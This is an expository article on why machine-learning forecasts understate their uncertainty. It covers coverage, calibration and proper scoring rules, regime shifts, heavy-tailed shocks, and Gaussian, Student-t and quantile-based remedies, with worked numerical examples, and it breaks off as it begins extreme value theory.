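# Overconfident Machine-Learning Forecasts under Regime Shifts and Heavy-Tailed Shocks, and the Methods Proposed to Correct Them

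## What does it mean for a forecast to be overconfident?

Forecasting models estimate future values of a quantity, such as electricity prices, hospital admissions or wind speed, from its past values. Many also give the uncertainty of the estimate, as a range or a full set of probabilities, because users often care less about the most likely outcome than about the bad ones. Grid operators use the edge of the range to decide how much reserve power to hold, and banks use it to decide how much capital to hold. A forecast is overconfident when the range is too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside it more often than the stated probability implies.

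A machine-learning model's stated uncertainty, like the rest of its forecast, is based on past data, so it can be wrong if the process changes after training or a shock is far larger than any in the record. Distinguishing an overconfident forecast from an unlucky one requires some terms, many of which meteorologists and statisticians developed before current models existed.

### From one number to a distribution

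A point forecast of tomorrow's wholesale electricity price, such as 80 euros per megawatt-hour, is a single value with no statement of uncertainty. A predictive distribution gives probabilities for all possible prices. It can be written as a cumulative distribution function $F(y)$, the probability that the outcome is $y$ or less. The inverse of this function gives the quantiles. For example, the price has a 5% probability of falling below the 5% quantile. If the 5% quantile is 60 euros and the 95% quantile is 110, the range from 60 to 110 is a 90% prediction interval. In general, an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ runs from the $\alpha/2$ quantile to the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile.

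A single outcome cannot show such an interval to be right or wrong, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. It takes a run of $n$ forecasts, with intervals $[L_i, U_i]$ and outcomes $y_i$, to compute the coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}$$

Coverage below the nominal level indicates overconfidence if it is measured over enough forecasts. Over 100 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of a well-calibrated 90% interval has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so 85% coverage is weak evidence of overconfidence and 70% is strong evidence. Coverage can be low because the intervals are too narrow for the noise or because they are centred in the wrong place, and low coverage alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. In either case, the stated uncertainty was too small for the errors that occurred.

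Calibration extends the same idea to every level at once: for each $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a share $\tau$ of outcomes should fall below the predicted $\tau$-quantile $\hat q_\tau$. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure departures from this with the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), which averages the gap over a set $Q$ of levels:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\left|\tau - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le \hat q_{\tau,i}\}\right|$$

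The error runs from 0 to 0.5 with their nine levels from 10% to 90%. As a loose guide, they treat values under 0.05 as much better than values over 0.15. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so they add a signed version, the nominal level minus the coverage, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive result means too many outcomes fell outside the intervals. Neither measure covers quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so a forecast can do well on both while its 99% interval is badly wrong.

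A forecast can easily be well calibrated without being useful. A weather service could issue the same distribution every day, based on decades of records, and its intervals would contain the outcome about as often as stated. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set the standard that most later work adopts, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Under this standard, a narrower interval is better only if its coverage is right.

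### Scores that combine the two

In practice people want one number with which to rank competing models, and the common ones put calibration and sharpness together. For an interval, the usual choice is the interval score, where lower is better:

$$S_\alpha(L,U;y) = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>U\}$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The others add a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of that distance adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

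For a single quantile the counterpart is the pinball loss. Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann (2024), in *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks*, use it both to train neural networks and to judge them:

$$\rho_\tau(\hat q, y) = \begin{cases}(1-\tau)(\hat q - y) & \hat q \ge y\\ \tau\,(y-\hat q) & \hat q < y\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome is above the predicted quantile and 0.05 per unit when it is below. Raising the prediction slightly therefore increases the loss by 0.05 per unit for every outcome below it and reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for every outcome above it. These changes balance exactly when 95% of outcomes lie below the prediction, so the expected loss is smallest at the true quantile.

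The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS becomes the absolute error, in the same unit as the data. A weighted sum of pinball losses over a grid of quantiles closely approximates the CRPS, and *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) computes it this way for electricity demand, using the 99 percentiles. In that paper, a correction to a Gaussian forecast improved the CRPS by only about 1%, from 285 to 281 megawatts, but improved the pinball loss at the 1% quantile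 by 14%. Most of the sum comes from the middle of the distribution, so even a large change in the tails has little effect on the CRPS.

These scores are proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the CRPS is strictly proper, so only the true distribution attains the minimum expected score. This makes the CRPS a sound way to compare forecasters, but a good score does not show that a forecaster is calibrated, because an overconfident forecaster with better information can still score better than a calibrated one.

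A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues makes this easy to check. On each of 10,000 occasions, it draws a state $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian, then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution, a Gaussian with variance 2. The other two know $\mu$ but issue distorted distributions. The "unfocused" forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down, and "Hamill's" forecaster picks at random among three faulty distributions. The last two rows of the table were not in the simulation, and their values follow from the formulas. Both of these forecasters know $\mu$, but one halves the true standard deviation and the other gives $\mu$ as a point forecast with no uncertainty.

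| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Half the true spread | 59% | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| Point forecast of $\mu$ | 0% | 0 | 0.80 |

The first four rows have almost the same coverage but quite different scores. The fifth is grossly overconfident, with 41% of outcomes outside its 90% interval, but knowing the state of the world compensates enough that its CRPS is level with Hamill's and much better than the climatological forecaster's. Even the bare point forecast ties with the climatological one in expectation, at 0.80 (the 0.78 is sampling noise).

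In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) prove that for any finite dataset and any quantile model perfectly calibrated on it, there is another model with a lower pinball loss at every quantile level but worse calibration. The proof doesn't establish how often training produces such a model, but it did in their synthetic experiment, where the test loss kept falling while calibration got worse, and the network settled on distributions narrower than the true noise. On glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that a scaled pinball loss ranked ARIMA, a classical linear model, as the best calibrated of their candidates, but the PCE contradicted this. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes a way to split the CRPS into parts, one of which, reliability, isolates calibration. If a paper reports only the total CRPS, readers can't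 distinguish a sharp, calibrated forecast from a sharper, miscalibrated one.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident in turbulence

Coverage has a blind spot of its own, and for changing conditions it is the more serious one. Suppose a series of daily price changes is calm on 95% of days, with standard deviation 1, and turbulent on the other 5%, with standard deviation 5. Both kinds of day are Gaussian with mean zero. A forecaster who issues one fixed interval every day needs about ±1.83 to cover 90% of outcomes. On calm days that interval covers 93%. On turbulent days it covers 29%. The total comes out right:

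$$0.95 \times 0.933 + 0.05 \times 0.286 \approx 0.90$$

Compare a forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming and widens the interval to match.

| Interval | Calm coverage | Turbulent coverage | Overall coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ±1.83 | 93% | 29% | 90% | 3.66 | 6.6 |
| Adjusted, ±1.64 or ±8.22 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.95 | 5.0 |

The fixed interval has the stated coverage and is narrower than the other. Somebody who applied the rule "sharpness subject to calibration" but checked calibration only across all days would choose it. The better forecaster gets the better interval score, because the fixed interval's misses on turbulent days are large. But nobody could tell from the fixed interval's score of 6.6 alone that it fails on seven turbulent days out of ten.

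A forecaster can thus be calibrated on average but overconfident on turbulent days, because intervals that are slightly too wide on calm days offset those that are too narrow on turbulent ones. Yet turbulent days are the ones for which people buy reserves and hold capital. Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. A year of 250 trading days has only about a dozen turbulent ones, which provide little evidence, and in a test period with none, coverage would be 93% and the intervals would appear a little too wide.

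The remedy in principle is to require calibration under stated conditions. Chung and colleagues distinguish three levels. Average calibration requires only that coverage be right over the whole dataset. Group calibration requires it within chosen subsets, such as volatile days or winter evenings. Individual calibration requires the predicted quantiles to be the true ones for every input, which no finite dataset can verify without further assumptions. In practice, forecasters can pick the groups that matter and report coverage for each. Economists recognized the problem early. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most work tested only unconditional coverage, even where the variance clearly changed over time, and built tests for conditional coverage. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that average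 measures still let overconfidence in some regions cancel against underconfidence in others, and proposes stricter error measures for forecasts many steps ahead. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the size of a model's past errors, also guarantees only average coverage in its basic form.

### One wild day, or a new regime?

Whether the fixed interval is overconfident depends on the order in which the turbulent days arrive. If they are scattered at random, with no warning, nobody can know the evening before which kind of day is coming, so every outcome is in effect a draw from the same distribution. That distribution has a heavy tail, with changes larger than 5 in size on about 1.6% of days, some twenty times as often as under a Gaussian with equal variance. In this case ±1.83 is the right 90% interval for every day. If the same turbulent days come in one unbroken block, the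 histogram of the whole series is the same, but the series now has a regime shift. After the first turbulent day a forecaster could know to expect more, and ±1.83 is far too narrow until the block ends.

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process, and the break is the date it starts. A large draw from a heavy tail, by contrast, leaves the next day's distribution unchanged. A shift can affect the level, as when prices settle around 150 euros instead of 50; the spread, as in the block of turbulent days; or the dynamics, as when spikes that used to fade overnight start to take weeks. Real shifts often combine these. According to Schlueter and colleagues, the European gas shock around the war in Ukraine altered both the trend and the volatility of prices.

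A one-off shock and a regime shift look alike on the first day, and for changes in level this can be proved briefly. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, describe a disturbance of size $\omega$ whose effect $k$ days later is $\omega\delta^k$. The disturbance is a one-off if $\delta = 0$, a permanent shift in level if $\delta = 1$, and a temporary change that dies away if $\delta$ is in between. On the day itself $k = 0$, so the effect is $\omega$ for every value of $\delta$, and the data cannot distinguish the cases. They conclude that it is impossible to classify an outlier at the very end of a series, which is the point from which forecasts are always made.

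The second day helps, but only partly. If the level has shifted, the next value should differ from the new level only by noise. A quiet second day does little to rule out a change in spread, because 29% of turbulent days still produce changes within ±1.83.

Methods for detecting breaks involve the same trade-off. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, give the example of a probe moving down a borehole, where the readings jump both when the rock changes and when the instrument briefly malfunctions. A standard least-squares method misclassified the malfunctions as changes of rock. They prove that any method of this type whose loss grows without limit will always put a single observation in its own segment if it is extreme enough. Capping the loss prevents this but requires a minimum segment length, so the method misses real changes that last less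 than the minimum and can confirm longer ones only after a delay.

Nor does a bigger jump always shorten the wait. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study a stream in which a share of observations, up to $\varepsilon$, may take any value whatever. Once the jump in the mean passes a certain size, the best achievable delay is of the order of

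$$\frac{\log(\Delta/\alpha)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of observations before the break and $\alpha$ here stands for the tolerated probability of a false alarm. The size of the jump has dropped out. Roughly, one absurd value has probability $\varepsilon$ however absurd it is, and $k$ of them in a row have probability $\varepsilon^k$, so from that point only the length of the run counts as evidence.

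The forecaster has to issue an interval for tomorrow. Treating a new regime as a one-off leaves the old narrow interval in place, with 29% coverage day after day in the example above. The opposite mistake, treating a one-off as a new regime, makes the interval too wide. Ledolter found in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* that an isolated outlier some way back in the record hardly moves the point forecasts, but prediction intervals are quite sensitive to it because it inflates the estimated variance.

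## Why does a model trained on point errors stay confident when conditions change?

Many forecasting models learn by minimising a point loss, which scores a single predicted value against the outcome, and this is a common explanation for their overconfidence. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Generative Modeling*, write that training for point estimates can produce miscalibration and overconfidence just when errors do the most harm. Their experiment on data from New York's electricity market doesn't test this, because the results table includes point errors but not the coverage of prediction intervals. Part of the claim follows from simple algebra, but the rest of the problem would affect any model fitted to past data, whatever its loss.

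### From the loss to the missing spread

Suppose a model has to give one number $c$ for an uncertain outcome $Y$. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-c)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-c)^2$$

The expected squared error of a point forecast $c$ is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between $c$ and the mean. The choice of $c$ doesn't affect the variance, so the error is smallest when $c$ is the mean. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at $\tau = 0.5$, so its minimiser is the median. Neither the mean nor the median measures the spread. If tomorrow's electricity price has a mean of 80 euros, the best output under squared error is 80 whether the standard deviation is 2 euros or 40.

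A user who wants an interval therefore has to add one, and squared error already implies a particular choice. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every forecast, the first term is a constant and the second is the squared error times a constant. Minimising squared error is thus equivalent to fitting a Gaussian whose variance never changes. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, point out that forecasters built on variational autoencoders, a type of generative network, mostly make this assumption without stating it. The constant variance that fits best is the average squared residual:

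$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

The 90% interval is then $\hat y \pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma$. Its width depends only on the size of past errors, so it stays the same whatever tomorrow's inputs are. The residuals should come from held-out data, because a flexible network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and residuals from that data would make the interval too narrow even if conditions never changed.

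### Two breaks and an unchanged interval

Measure everything in units of the old error, so that $\hat\sigma = 1$ and the 90% interval is ±1.645 around the forecast. Now let the standard deviation triple, with the forecast still centred correctly. The interval reaches only 0.548 of the new standard deviations in each direction, and its coverage is

$$P(|Z|\le 1.645/3) = 2\Phi(0.548)-1 \approx 0.42$$

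where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. If instead the spread stays the same but the mean moves up by two standard deviations, the coverage is

$$\Phi(1.645-2)-\Phi(-1.645-2) = \Phi(-0.355)-\Phi(-3.645) \approx 0.36$$

| | Coverage | Outcomes above | Outcomes below | Half-width needed for 90% around the old centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.64 |
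| Standard deviation triples | 42% | 29% | 29% | 4.93 |
| Mean rises by 2 | 36% | 64% | 0.01% | 3.28 |

In every row, the model still gives ±1.645 as its 90% interval. The side on which the misses fall helps diagnose the break. After a rise in the mean, nearly all the misses are above the interval, and moving its centre would restore 90% coverage at the original width. Widening the interval would also restore it, but the interval would have to be twice as wide.

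Most forecasting models use recent values as inputs, so their forecasts adjust to a new level, but only partly. For example, suppose a series closes half the gap to its long-run level each day, plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the long-run level rises by 4. A model fitted before the break still pulls every forecast halfway towards the old level, so its forecasts are on average 2 units too low for as long as the new regime lasts, unless someone refits it. The last row of the table shows this case. Some pretrained forecasters also rescale each input window, so their intervals can widen with recent volatility, but a residual-based interval of fixed width cannot.

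### Why forecasts of noisy series go flat

Point forecasts can also look confident because they vary so little. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with squared error to predict the next hourly return of each of 1,000 US stocks from its previous 96 hours. The spread of the forecasts across stocks was 0.027 times the spread of the actual returns, a ratio they call amplitude. When they predicted trading volume for the same stocks instead, the amplitude was 0.391.

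Most of the difference comes from how predictable the two targets are. Write the outcome as $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is its mean given everything known beforehand and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable. The best forecast under squared error is $\mu$, and its amplitude is

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\mu)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

where SNR is the variance of the predictable part divided by that of the noise. With an SNR of 0.01, a perfect forecaster's predictions have only a tenth of the spread of the outcomes. Absolute error doesn't avoid this, because the median equals the mean when the noise is symmetric. For an imperfect forecast, the amplitude after the best possible rescaling equals its correlation with the outcome. The stock-return forecasts had an average correlation of 0.046, so by a rough calculation they should have been about 1.7 times as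 spread out as they were. Low predictability accounts for most of the flatness, and imperfect fitting for some.

The same pattern appeared outside finance. Wan and colleagues ran two pretrained forecasters, Chronos and TimesFM, on 97 public benchmark tasks. On tasks where simple fitted models explained at least 30% of the variance, both forecasters' predictions kept about three quarters of the target's amplitude. On the six tasks where the simple models explained less than 5%, the predictions kept under 6% of the amplitude.

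"Forecast collapse" also refers to a poor ranking of the stocks, which has a separate cause. Squared error scores each stock on its own, so two sets of forecasts can have the same error but rank the stocks differently. Training only on the correlation between forecasts and returns across stocks raised that correlation from 0.046 to 0.124, but made the forecasts 25 times as spread out as the returns. A loss that combined squared error with the correlation reached 0.126, with forecasts 1.8 times as spread out as the returns.

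A flat forecast can still be well calibrated. Suppose hourly returns have a standard deviation of 1% and a model can predict 0.2% of their variance, roughly what a correlation of 0.046 implies. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.999%, so the correct 90% interval is about ±1.64%, practically as wide as with no model. A forecast near zero with that interval is well calibrated. It is a mistake to read a flat line on a chart as a prediction of calm. Wan and colleagues also note that a predictive distribution can keep its full spread while its mean or median hardly moves.

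### Letting the network predict its own variance

An obvious remedy is to replace the constant $\sigma$ with a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that the network predicts, along with the mean $\mu(x)$, for each input $x$. Training then minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Alternatively, the network can predict several quantiles and be trained with the pinball loss, which doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. If large price changes tend to follow large price changes, either model can learn to widen its interval after a turbulent day, unlike a model with a fixed variance.

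The Gaussian version has known training faults. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace one of them to the gradient, the quantity that determines how strongly each data point corrects the model. For the predicted mean it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\left[\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

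A model might have an error of 1 at one point and 0.1 at another, with a predicted standard deviation that has adjusted to match each error. Under squared error, the gradients are 1 and 0.1 in size, so training concentrates on the badly fitted point. Under the likelihood, they are 1 and 10, so the badly fitted point has a tenth of the influence of the other. Its fit therefore stays bad and its predicted variance stays high.

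This can stop learning altogether. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. With squared error, the network reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates, but with the likelihood it was still far from that fit after 10 million and treated part of the curve as noise. Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary likelihood, while $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At $\beta = 0.5$, which generally worked best, the two points in the example have equal influence.

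Wang and colleagues see the same down-weighting as an advantage. If the variances are known, weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance gives the most efficient estimate of the mean, while squared error gives an unbiased but noisier one. Both views can be right, because the weighting helps when a large error is noise but does harm when the model hasn't learned that region yet. Early in training, the network cannot distinguish these two cases.

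A stalled fit makes a model underconfident by leaving the variance too high, but a network flexible enough to pass through every training point can become overconfident. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, show that once a residual reaches zero, the likelihood improves without limit as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. Penalising complexity in the mean can push the model to the other extreme, where it predicts a flat line and treats all variation as noise. The researchers found a sharp transition between these outcomes when the penalties are weak, and good fits only in a limited region of penalty settings.

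Researchers disagree about how much the stalled fits matter in practice. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) suggests that they could explain why results vary so much between training runs at intermediate sample sizes, but offers this as motivation, not proof. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally didn't see stalled fits. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the mean had converged. Jordahn and colleagues did see the predicted variances shrink to near zero. These variances were often still larger where the errors were larger, so multiplying them all by one constant fitted on held-out data corrected most of the problem.

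Jordahn and colleagues trained a network on squared error alone, froze it, and then fitted a simple variance model to its internal features using held-out data. On molecular properties, ages estimated from photographs and other tasks, this mostly matched or beat networks that learned mean and variance together, although β-NLL did better on California house prices. The main comparison involved no regime shift, but it is good evidence that a network trained on a point loss keeps the information needed to estimate spread, which a second step can recover.

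### Noise and uncertainty about the model

Even a well-trained variance output measures only one source of error. Researchers distinguish noise in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), which no amount of data can reduce, from uncertainty about the model itself (epistemic uncertainty), which more data can reduce. If $\theta$ ranges over models that fit the past about equally well, the total variance of a forecast is

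$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma_\theta^2(x)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

A single network with a variance output estimates the noise in the data but leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. An ensemble estimates both by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how far their forecasts differ. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network many times with random parts switched off.

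Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compared these approaches on German day-ahead electricity prices from December 2023 to November 2024. The last two rows of the table use conformal prediction.

| Model | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with Gaussian likelihood | 81.5% | 58.8 |
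| Ensemble of ten such networks | 85.8% | 62.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | 87.4% | 61.4 |
| First network's point forecast, width from recent errors | 87.9% | 66.7 |
| Linear model with squared error, width from recent errors | 91.4% | 52.8 |

Adding model uncertainty helped, but the model trained on a point loss had the best coverage and the narrowest intervals. Its advantage may not come from squared error, because Lebedev and colleagues refitted this linear model on a rolling window, while the networks' training data ended in November 2022. The first and fourth rows make a fairer comparison because both use the same network. There, recent held-out errors were a better guide to the test year than a variance learned from older data. Replacing the learned variance with the size of those errors raised coverage by more than six points but widened the intervals.

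The study also included an evidential network, which is meant to estimate noise and model uncertainty in a single run. It had the lowest average absolute error of any network in the study, but its 90% intervals covered only 13.4% of prices. Lebedev and colleagues suspect that a known problem with vanishing gradients is the cause. Including uncertainty in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the intervals will be wide enough.

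Regime shifts also create what Lebedev and colleagues call domain-shift uncertainty. All the members of an ensemble learn from the same past data. If prices start to respond differently to wind generation, the members can all be wrong in the same way, and the interval will be narrow because their forecasts agree closely.

### What any model fitted to the past would suffer

If the point loss were the main cause of overconfidence after conditions change, methods that learn a spread should keep their coverage much better. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests this, though mostly on engineering measurements and not time series. It compares 12 methods on seven datasets. The methods include ensembles, quantile regression, conformal methods and Gaussian processes (models whose uncertainty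 normally grows with distance from the data). In the hardest setting, the methods were tested on data from outside the training conditions, for example on concrete older than any specimen in the training set or engines developing a new type of fault.

The intervals were meant to contain 95% of outcomes. On test data resembling the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked (p = 0.63), though seven datasets are too few to rule out moderate differences.

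The reasons differed by method. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing at the edge of the training range, because a decision tree treats every input beyond its last split alike. Ensemble members disagreed more where the ensemble's errors were larger, but not by enough. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range. More careful tuning on the original data didn't solve the problem either, since gains there had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under hard shift.

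Time series forecasts show a milder form of this overconfidence even without an abrupt change in conditions. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) fits a second model to predict the size of a forecasting model's errors from that model's internal features. When the method was not updated during the test period, its nominal 90% intervals covered between 79.5% and 88.7% of actual values on 12 datasets of weather, traffic, electricity and solar power. The intervals varied with the inputs, but the method had learned the relation between inputs and errors from past data.

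The choice of loss matters once a new regime is under way. A model with a variance output can widen its interval after the first large changes if its training data included similar turbulence. In the example where the standard deviation triples, a fixed interval stays at 42% coverage until someone recomputes the residuals. Recomputing them over a rolling window improves coverage only slowly. With a 100-day window, ten days of the new regime raise the estimated variance from 1 to about 1.8, which widens the interval to ±2.21 and brings coverage to 54%.

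On the first day of an unannounced break, however, no choice of loss can help. All the inputs come from the old regime, so any model's forecast is the same as if nothing had changed. A forecaster can only allow for breaks in advance. Suppose each day carries a 2% chance that the standard deviation triples, and the forecaster knows this exactly. The correct predictive distribution is then a mixture, 98% a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and 2% a Gaussian with standard deviation 3. Its 90% interval is ±1.69 instead of ±1.645, and if the break comes, coverage that day is 43% instead of 42%. The allowance has a much larger effect in the tails, where the 99.9% interval widens from ±3.29 to ±5.88.

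## How do heavy tails defeat error bars, and does a heavier-tailed model fix them?

Error bars can also fail without any lasting change in the process, because some processes produce extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would. Under a Gaussian, a move of more than five standard deviations in either direction has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million, or once in nearly 7,000 years of daily trading. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, the probability is about 1 in 310, or once in 15 months. A Gaussian model with exactly the right mean and variance can therefore understate the risk of such a move more than 5,000-fold.

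### Which moments exist

The tails of a Student-t distribution shrink as a power of the distance from the centre. For large $y$,

$$P(|Y|>y)\approx C\,y^{-a}$$

The exponent $a$ is the tail index (some authors use that name for its inverse), and a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. For a Student-t distribution, $a$ equals the degrees of freedom. With $a=3$, doubling the size of a large move divides the probability of a move at least that large by about eight, and a move of at least ten standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 2,400. Under a Gaussian, doubling the size from five standard deviations to ten divides the probability by about $4\times10^{16}$.

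The tail index also determines which averages are finite. The $p$-th moment is

$$\mathbb{E}|Y|^p=\int_0^\infty p\,y^{p-1}\,P(|Y|>y)\,dy$$

For large $y$ the integrand behaves like $y^{p-1-a}$, so the integral is finite only if $p<a$. If $a=3$, the variance is finite, but the fourth moment, which determines how precisely we can estimate the variance from a sample, is infinite. If $a \le 2$, the variance is infinite, and a standard deviation computed from data does not converge as the sample grows.

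Even when the variance exists, a sample usually understates it. For the scaled Student-t above, a quarter of the variance comes from moves beyond five standard deviations, which occur on 0.3% of days. A year of 250 trading days has a 44% chance of containing no such move, and in those years the sample variance averages three quarters of the true variance. Years with an enormous move overstate the variance enough to make the average over all years correct, but by a rough calculation about 70% of one-year samples understate it. As samples get longer, the understatements shrink, but the share of samples that understate the variance tends to two thirds instead of one half.

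### Right variance, wrong interval

Suppose a forecaster knows the true variance and puts Gaussian intervals around the same Student-t outcomes.

| Nominal level | Gaussian half-width | Actual share of misses | Correct half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 6.5% | 1.36 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 4.3% | 1.84 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 2.1% | 3.37 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 1.1% | 7.46 |

The Gaussian intervals are too wide at coverage levels up to about 96% and too narrow above that. At 99.9%, outcomes fall outside them eleven times as often as stated. Machine-learning papers usually check coverage at 90%, where these forecasts would appear slightly underconfident.

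Replacing the Gaussian formula with the quantiles of past errors solves the problem only for quantile levels that the data reach, because no empirical quantile can exceed the largest past observation. Training with the pinball loss has the same limit, since once a constant prediction is above every observation, raising it further only increases the loss. If 251 days are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest value, so the next day breaks a 250-day record with probability 1/251, or 0.4%. Someone who uses the record as a 99.9% quantile will see about four times the stated number of misses. The misses can also be large. With a tail index of 3, about one in eight record-breaking values is more than twice the old record.

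### Student-t and mixture outputs

The simplest remedy is to change the distribution that a network predicts. Instead of a mean and a variance, it can give a centre $\mu$, a scale $s$ and degrees of freedom $\nu$, and training then minimises the Student-t negative log-likelihood:

$$-\log p(y)=\log s+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)+c(\nu)$$

where $c(\nu)$ doesn't depend on the data. This also changes what the network learns from a shock. The gradient for the centre is

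$$\frac{(\nu+1)(\mu-y)}{\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2}$$

With $\nu=3$ and $s=1$, an error of 1 gives a Student-t model a gradient of size 1, but an error of 10 gives only 0.39. Under a Gaussian with unit variance, the gradient for the error of 10 would be ten times as large as for the error of 1. A single extreme day therefore has little effect on a Student-t model, but the first days of a real shift in level also look extreme, so the model adjusts to the shift slowly.

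Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, used a linear model with Student-t errors for six exchange-traded funds and added a recurrent network to predict the linear model's residuals. Their forecasts were more accurate than competing models', especially during the COVID-19 crisis and the energy shock around the war in Ukraine. But part of the gain may come from the network, and greater accuracy is not evidence that the error bars had better coverage.

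A mixture of Gaussians is the other common output, and several pretrained forecasters use one type or the other. A mixture can imitate a heavy tail within the range of the data, but beyond that range its tail shrinks as fast as the widest component's. The mixture from the end of the last section, with a 2% chance that the standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, gives a move of at least 15 units a probability of about 1 in 87 million.

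### Fitting the tail separately

Extreme value theory provides a way to extrapolate beyond the largest observation. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out, a region without data holds no information, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption. The theory's assumption is mild, and most well-known distributions satisfy it. Above a high threshold $u$, the tail is close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

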